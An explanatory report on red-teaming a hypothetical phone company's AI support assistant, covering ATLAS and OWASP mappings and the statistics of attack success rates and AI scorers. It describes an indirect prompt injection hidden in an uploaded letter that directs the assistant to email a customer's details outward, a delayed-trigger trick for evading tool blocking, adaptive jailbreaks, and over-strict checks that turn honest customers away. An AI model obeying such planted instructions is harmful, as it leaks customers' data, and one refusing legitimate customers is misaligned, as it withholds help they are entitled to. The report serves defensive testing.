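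| Fails | Fails | The assistant stops this fraudster but can't help a customer who has lost her phone |
| Fails | Succeeds | The assistant checks the wrong thing |

The last result is plausible. If the assistant asks for the amount of the latest bill, Joan may not remember it, but the fraudster can read it from the letter.

Because a model may respond differently each time, the testers might make each request 30 times. Suppose the email changes in 4 of the 30 fraudulent attempts and 27 of the 30 genuine ones. The developers then add a stricter instruction, and the figures fall to 0 and 9. A report that included only the fraud figure would make this look like a complete success, although two-thirds of the customers who had been getting help no longer do. Meta faces the same trade-off with account recovery on Instagram.

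### An attack that arrives in a document

Suppose the company's complaints staff use a version of the assistant that can search customers' letters and send email. A customer with an ordinary account uploads a letter complaining about a bill. The customer has added an instruction, in print too faint for a person to notice, for the assistant to send Joan's details to an outside address. Weeks later, an employee asks for a summary of recent complaints, and the assistant retrieves the letter.

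The attacker knows that the company accepts uploaded letters and guesses that an AI system reads them, but doesn't know when or for whom. The complaint itself is the pretext, so it has to look ordinary enough for the company to file it. The scenario tests for Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure from the OWASP Top 10.

In ATLAS, hiding the text is LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), and getting the letter into the archive is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). When the model reads the instruction, the attack becomes LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001). If the assistant sends the email, that step is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086).

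The test succeeds if a canary from Joan's record arrives in a mailbox the testers control. MITRE notes that some agents block certain tools during any turn in which they read untrusted content, and that attackers can get around this by telling the agent to wait for a later message (AML.T0094). The testers should therefore ask a few more ordinary questions before recording a failure.

For the control case, the testers upload an honest letter from a customer who openly asks the company to send future bills to her daughter. The assistant should include this request in the summary and leave the decision to the employee. An assistant that ignored everything resembling an instruction would be useless, because complaints are mostly requests.

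The testers stop when the first email arrives. They then delete the letter from the archive, the search index and the assistant's memory, so the instruction can't affect later tests.

### Mappings between the two frameworks

OWASP maps its categories to entries in other frameworks. According to Invicti, the 2025 Top 10 had separate links under each category, while the 2026 edition has one appendix that maps all ten categories to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, and lists the version of each framework used. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which followed in September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

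If the telephone company's testers find Excessive Agency, they can use a mapping to look up related ATLAS techniques and try those next. An auditor who works with a different framework can use a mapping to see where the finding belongs in that framework. But a link between two entries shows only that they are related, not that they are equivalent or in what order an attacker would use the techniques.

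ATLAS and OWASP cannot be mapped one-to-one, because a single ATLAS technique can correspond to two OWASP categories depending on what the attacker writes. The hostile letter is an example of RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), in which the planted content may be an instruction or a false statement. If the attacker uses the letter to instruct the assistant to send out Joan's details, the nearest OWASP category is Prompt Injection. If the attacker falsely writes that the company has abolished its cancellation fee, and the assistant repeats this to customers, the nearest is Data and Model Poisoning.

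Planting the letter also fits several ATLAS techniques. Besides RAG Poisoning and Prompt Infiltration, it could be classified as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which covers tampering with a data source that an agent reaches through a tool. MITRE acknowledges that this technique overlaps with Prompt Infiltration when the content arrives through a public-facing application. Prompt Infiltration has the maturity grade Demonstrated and Tool Data Poisoning only Feasible, so a team that skipped everything graded Feasible might keep or drop the same attack depending on its label.

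Unofficial mappings need more care. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, which predates the 2026 Top 10, links Prompt Injection to both LLM Prompt Injection and Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). MITRE now lists sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data, such as Black-Box Transfer, only under predictive AI, which includes classifiers. These sub-techniques might help someone attack the telephone company's spam filter, but they have little to do with a false story typed into a chat window.

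Mappings also go out of date. In April 2026, ATT&CK made Impersonation a sub-technique of its new Social Engineering entry, T1684, as Positive Technologies reported. The July release of ATLAS still links its own Impersonation entry to ATT&CK's T1656. That release also has at least one wrong cross-reference, a link for Steal Web Session Cookie that uses the number of Deploy AI Agent. A report should therefore give each technique's name as well as its number.

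### What 20 scenarios cover

Suppose the telephone company wants to know how much its tests cover. It could make a grid from the ten OWASP categories, three channels (web chat, documents, and messages from other companies' AI agents) and three actors (a fraudster without an account, a dishonest customer and an honest one). The grid would have 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 cells. If each scenario fills one cell, 20 scenarios cover at most 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%. Twenty scenarios are also too few to test every category through every channel, which would take 30.

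The company could raise the percentage without testing anything more. The support-assistant scenario belongs to two OWASP categories, so it could count as two cells. If all 20 scenarios counted twice, coverage would rise to 44%. The company could instead remove the nine Supply Chain cells, which nobody can test from a chat window. Coverage would then be about 25% of the remaining 81 cells, but Supply Chain would still be untested.

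The grid also gives every cell equal weight. A fraudster who exploits Excessive Agency through the chat could take over Joan's phone number, which is much more worrying than an honest customer running up a large computing bill through a document.

A cell may be ticked after very little testing. An attack that works 95% of the time still fails one attempt in twenty, so a single failure rules out very little. An attack that works 9.5% of the time would fail thirty independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Making 30 attempts at each of 20 scenarios takes 600 attempts. Spread over all 90 cells, those 600 would allow only six or seven per cell, and an attack that works 35% of the time would still fail seven in a row about one time in twenty.

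A different story in the same cell might still work at once.

### Choosing the 20

The company could begin with the harms in its threat model, as Microsoft's red team does, and give more scenarios to the worse ones. One possible division is:

| Harm | Scenarios | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over a customer's account | 7 | The losses are large and anyone can reach the chat |
| One customer's details reach another person | 5 | The assistant can read every record |
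| A document changes what the assistant does | 3 | Staff may never see the hidden instruction |
| A customer gets wrong advice about emergency calls | 2 | The error could cost a life |
| One user runs up a large computing bill | 1 | A spending cap limits the loss |
| Not decided in advance | 2 | Testers can follow up surprises |

Wrong advice about emergency calls gets two scenarios even though Misinformation ranks only seventh on OWASP's list. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement of the 2026 list, Michael Bargury of Zenity suggests that companies start with Excessive Agency, where experts' judgement and incident records agree most clearly. That is good advice for an assistant that can change account details, but it would be less useful for one that can only answer questions from the help pages.

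For each harm, some scenarios should differ in only one respect. If the testers try the lost-phone story several times as a fraudster who has Joan's last bill and several times as one who doesn't, they can learn how much the bill helps. If they changed the story, the channel and the actor together, they wouldn't know which change had made the difference.

MITRE ATLAS's maturity grades are only a rough guide to what to test, partly because they can change within months. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation rose from Demonstrated in February 2026 to Realized by July, so a team that ranked its tests by the February grades would have ranked it too low. The grades are also inconsistent. The more general AI Agent Tool Invocation was still Demonstrated in July, although an attacker who destroys data through an agent's tool has also invoked the tool.

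ATLAS may also be the wrong catalogue for some of these attacks. MITRE has a separate Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques. For account takeovers, the telephone company could use F3 alongside ATLAS to consider how a thief would profit from the new email address.

After choosing the 20 scenarios, the testers can check the OWASP list and ATLAS for anything important they left out. If no scenario involves the assistant's memory, for instance, they should have a reason, such as that the assistant keeps none. Otherwise, they can swap a weaker scenario for one that tests it.

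Some scenarios can become automated tests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reports that MITRE's first playbooks for imitating attacks on company chatbots include code that lets the user choose the model. The telephone company could repeat its scenarios the same way whenever it changes models.

### Whether frameworks turn testing into a checklist

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Critics of coverage scores also worry about checklists, but they fear that teams will treat ATLAS itself as one.

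Some evidence suggests that the two frameworks complement each other. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 and found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the case studies, and some vulnerabilities were specific to one kind of input or output. OWASP's categories also did not cover attackers' preparations. In the telephone company's scenario, the theft of Joan's letter matches an ATLAS technique but no OWASP category, so a team that used only OWASP might never ask what the fraudster knows.

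This supports using both frameworks, but it doesn't show that they improve tests. Ogbanufe and Agrawal measured how well the case studies fit the categories, not how many flaws testers found with their help. A category that rarely appears in the case studies may still be common in practice, since victims don't report every attack.

The evidence against coverage scores is stronger, but it comes from tools that detect attacks on conventional computers. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) studied the detection rules of three commercial products and one public collection, all labelled with ATT&CK techniques. They found that many techniques can't be turned into detection rules, so a score of 100% isn't a realistic goal. They also examined 37 specific threats for which at least two of the products had rules, and found that products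 covering the same technique did not consistently cover the same threats.

One reason is that a technique can cover many different actions. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Antonia Feffer (2026) of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of an attacker who schedules a task on a Windows computer. The attacker might use a command, a script or a direct change to the system's settings, and a rule that detects one may miss the others. Feffer calls these methods implementations. If a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its coverage is 2/8, even if a chart marks the whole technique green. The center also scores how easily an attacker could evade a rule and how well the rule distinguishes attacks from normal activity.

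The research firm Forrester makes the same objection in *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, arguing that detecting one version of a technique does not indicate performance against another. The problem is probably worse for AI applications, because Windows has a limited number of ways to schedule a task, while a fraudster can tell the telephone company's assistant an unlimited number of stories.

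These findings are evidence against using a framework as a score, but not against using it to think of attacks or record them. Researchers could test whether frameworks help with those tasks by having some teams attack an application with the OWASP list and ATLAS and others attack it without them, then comparing the flaws they find. None of these studies did this. Frameworks probably help inexperienced testers most, since experts are less likely to forget about documents or memory. They may do harm if a manager rewards the team for filling cells, because the quickest way to fill a cell is to try one easy attack and move on.

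The telephone company can use Feffer's idea without the software. Its testers could list the ways an attacker might get Joan's email changed, including a plain request, a false story, a hidden instruction in a letter and a misleading summary passed to an employee. If they list eight ways and try two, their report should put "2 of 8" beside AI Agent Tool Invocation, with the number of attempts at each. The list includes only the ways the testers thought of, so they should add to it whenever the fraud team or an outside tester finds another.

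## What successful and failed attacks show

In the telephone company's example, the assistant changed Joan's contact email in 4 of the fraudster's 30 attempts, which proves that the company has a problem. Suppose the testers also upload 30 letters with hidden instructions, and none of them works. That result is much weaker evidence that the letters are harmless, and its value depends on how the testers chose the letters and scored the results.

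### Findings and striking outputs

A finding is a failure that someone else can reproduce, with a stated condition, consequence and severity. The one about Joan's email might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A stranger uses the public web chat without logging in and knows the amount of Joan's last bill |
| Reproduction | The email changed in 4 of 30 attempts on the version of 3 November |
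| Consequence | Password resets go to the stranger, who can then take over Joan's phone number |
| Severity | Critical, because anyone can reach the chat and the customer could lose a lot of money |

A reproducible attack doesn't have to work every time. Another tester who makes 30 attempts should expect a few successes, though not necessarily four.

An alarming output may not be a finding. Suppose the assistant tells a tester that it has moved Joan's number to a new SIM card, but the database shows that the number never moved, and the tester can't get the same reply again. The developers have nothing to fix yet. If the false message keeps appearing, it becomes a finding about misinformation, probably with a lower severity than a real takeover of her number.

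According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the prompt and the reply, the type of risk, a risk level and their reasons for it. The reasons are useful because an attack's severity is different from its success rate. For example, an attack that takes over an account once in 100 attempts is worse than one that makes the assistant rude every time.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the setting in which the model is tested. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Reporting that the model "resists prompt injection" would have been accurate for the coding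 environment but badly misleading for the graphical interface.

### One success and many failures

One genuine success disproves the claim that no stranger can change Joan's email, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next stranger may try something new. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of red teaming to find such a success an "existence proof". The paper exempts this use from most of its criticism of success rates, because it doesn't depend on measuring how often an attack works.

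Failed attacks can still put an upper limit on how often attacks of the same kind are likely to succeed. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts.

The same reasoning puts an upper bound on *p* after a run of failures. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, because any higher success rate would produce *n* straight failures less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

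| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The 30 failed letters therefore don't rule out an attack that would almost certainly work for someone who sent 50 more. Even after 300 failures, the success rate could still be 1%.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3% of scenarios. That is a very good result for a browser agent, but calling the problem "solved" would require testing many more scenarios. The bound also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet on real websites.

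A single successful attack can even be evidence that such failures are rare. Suppose the telephone company wants to know whether its assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases or 0.5%, and it sends 520 test questions. It should expect about five dangerous answers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. By Kaur's formula, getting no dangerous answers would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and getting one would still favour it by about 7 to 1. The company should still fix the cause of that one answer, but such answers are probably rare.

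Testing with 520 questions reveals very little about much rarer harms. A system that gives one dangerous answer in 2,000 is only about 1.3 times as likely to get through the test without a dangerous answer as one that gives one in 1,000.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt that helps with the next. Real tests often break both assumptions.

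Targets differ in difficulty. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. They were probably lower because some targets were much harder than others. If half of a set of targets can't be broken and each attempt on the other half has a 10% chance of success, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%. But 100 attempts on each target would break about half of them, not 99%.

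*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* deals with this by letting *p* vary from one request to another. The 2026 paper also suggests reporting how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%.

Test messages can also be too similar. If the testers write 12 stories and reword each one 25 times, the 300 messages amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. The standard correction divides the number of messages by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per story and ρ measures how similar the results are for messages that share a story. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 messages carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

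The assumption fails most seriously when attackers adapt. A fraudster whose story doesn't work can find out why and change it, so the tenth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second independent trial would have to start again, with a different tester or at least without any knowledge of the first.

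### Defences that adaptive attackers broke

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed collection of attacks or a general-purpose attack program. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack they expected to work and gave it plenty of computing power to improve by trial and error. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

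The Spotlighting defence marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay particular attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching, another defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive one.

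The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. As a group, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since only one participant had to succeed for a scenario to count as broken. But it shows that people can break a defence that withstood an automated attack.

These results prove that the defences can be broken, but they don't show that a typical criminal would break them. For some filters, the attack program received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a customer in a web chat would not see. The researchers also deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Even so, the original near-zero attack success rates were poor evidence of safety.

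The pattern also appears in newer models. The research institute AI4I (2026) tried fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, about 50,000 times against each of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. At most 0.2% of these attempts succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and most of those took only one or two rewrites. A team that had used only the fixed disguises would have measured their success rate precisely but missed nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks.

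A failed adaptive attack can be strong evidence that a system is acceptable if the attacker usually breaks unacceptable systems and rarely breaks acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, a team breaks 90% of systems with an unacceptable weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new system, its failure multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine, so a company that started at 50% confidence should move to 90%. If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and confidence would rise to 60%.

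These rates are invented, but a company can estimate the first by planting known weaknesses and seeing how often the team finds them. The second is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

### Why success rates from different exercises rarely match

Many published attack success rates give the share of goals that an attacker reached at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. The attack on Joan's email succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13%. Counted by goals, the rate is 100%, because the testers had one goal and reached it.

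Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

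They also sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies unusually random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. That study's best jailbreak had reached 88% against the same model. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

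The limit on attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks under the same limits. Against one Llama model, TAP, which uses a second model to improve its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five attempts, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt and tries again, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 attempts, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. The five-attempt ranking is more relevant to a company that locks out users after five suspicious messages, and the 100-attempt ranking to one with no such limit.

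The choice of goals also affects the results. Some of the supposedly harmful requests in the study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a model that answered all ten would have looked dangerous without doing much wrong.

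Success rates also vary with the attacker, so a result from a public competition with cash prizes should not be compared directly with one from two employees working for a week. Reports often omit the information readers would need to adjust for such differences. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

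*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes measuring how long an attacker takes to first succeed within a fixed limit on strategies and messages. The telephone company would learn more about the effort an attack takes than it would from a percentage alone, but it could still compare results only between tests with the same goals and the same definition of success.

### How AI scorers go wrong

A person or a program has to judge whether each attack succeeded. In CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools, more than half of those that could directly run tests used AI to score the replies. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

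The choice of scorer can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. An AI scorer that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

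To measure a scorer's errors, researchers compare it with human judgements. Precision is the share of replies flagged by the scorer that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the scorer flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four scorers on 596 replies, each labelled by three people:

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
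| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao asked to act as judges. The weakest missed 94% of the harmful replies, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the tested models were very safe. Larger models or better instructions would probably improve the results, but Gao didn't test either.

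Scorers can also make attacks look more successful than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed 6,642 replies that one AI scorer had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. Four other scorers did little better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. They would be more accurate on ordinary test results, which include the obvious refusals that the first scorer had filtered out of this sample.

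Using several scorers did not reliably prevent mistakes, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Such mistakes most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make thousands of attempts, since each harmless reply could be wrongly scored as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

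False alarms are a particular problem when real successes are rare. Suppose the telephone company makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. A scorer that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones. The company would see a success rate of 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes.

The scorer's errors can also differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate, 50%, and a scorer that is right 80% of the time on each. If its errors are mostly missed successes on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, the measured success rates could be 46% and 60%.

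The company can tell from the database whether Joan's email changed, but it might need an AI scorer to judge whether thousands of answers about emergency calls are dangerous. People should then check the flagged answers and a random sample of the others. If they check only the flagged ones, they can correct false alarms but won't find the dangerous answers the scorer missed.

### Turning findings into automated tests

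A good finding can become a test that the company repeats after every update. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. Human testers found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and GPT-4 used their prompts as examples to generate many more. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether that model refused the forbidden requests or rewrote them to comply with policy.

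After an exercise, OpenAI's staff first have to decide what the right behaviour is. They check whether an existing policy covers each example, and if none does, they consider writing a new one or changing how the model should behave. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, for instance, created a risk of fraud and was also not how the product should work. OpenAI used recordings from that exercise to help build tests for unwanted changes of voice. The recordings included many accents, so OpenAI also used them to check whether the model performed and refused consistently for different speakers.

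Other findings led to new kinds of experiments. For example, testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, so OpenAI tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read.

Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they mostly try variations on attacks people have already found. The DALL-E 3 test checked the written request, so it could not catch a harmless-looking request that produced a forbidden image. GPT-4 also wrote the variations and graded the results, so both steps could have missed a type of request that it didn't recognise as harmful. For the telephone company, testing 1,000 variations on the lost-phone story would not reveal that a hidden instruction in a letter also works.

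The tests also become outdated as the product changes. If the assistant gains a tool for moving phone numbers, the old tests will still check only the contact email. Human testers need to examine the new tool first, and their findings can then become new examples for the automated tests.

### Retesting a fix

After the developers gave the assistant stricter instructions, the fraudster's successes fell from 4 in 30 to none. If the instructions had made no difference, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all four successes came before the change. The improvement is probably real, but the fraudster's success rate could still be nearly 10%.

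Small improvements are even harder to confirm. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. A fix in ordinary code, such as a required PIN, needs far fewer repeated tests because developers can inspect the rule.

Anthropic published a larger before-and-after test of safeguards for browser agents. Its internal attack program adapted its prompts and had 100 attempts in each environment. The program succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure is based on more than 2,000 attempts, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But developers may fit their defences to an attack program they know well, so the telephone company should also have someone else attack its fix, using stories the developers have never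 seen.

It should also count how many honest customers the new version turns away. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block more harmless text. The telephone company's stricter instructions had a similar effect in the control case.

Wrongful refusals are usually easier to measure than attacks, because honest customers aren't searching for the assistant's weak points. A few hundred of last month's requests, with personal details removed, should be a fairly good guide to next month's. The sample needs to include enough people who have lost a phone or forgotten a PIN, since a stricter check is most likely to shut them out. If no version of the assistant can tell them from fraudsters, the company may have to ask them to bring proof of identity to a shop.
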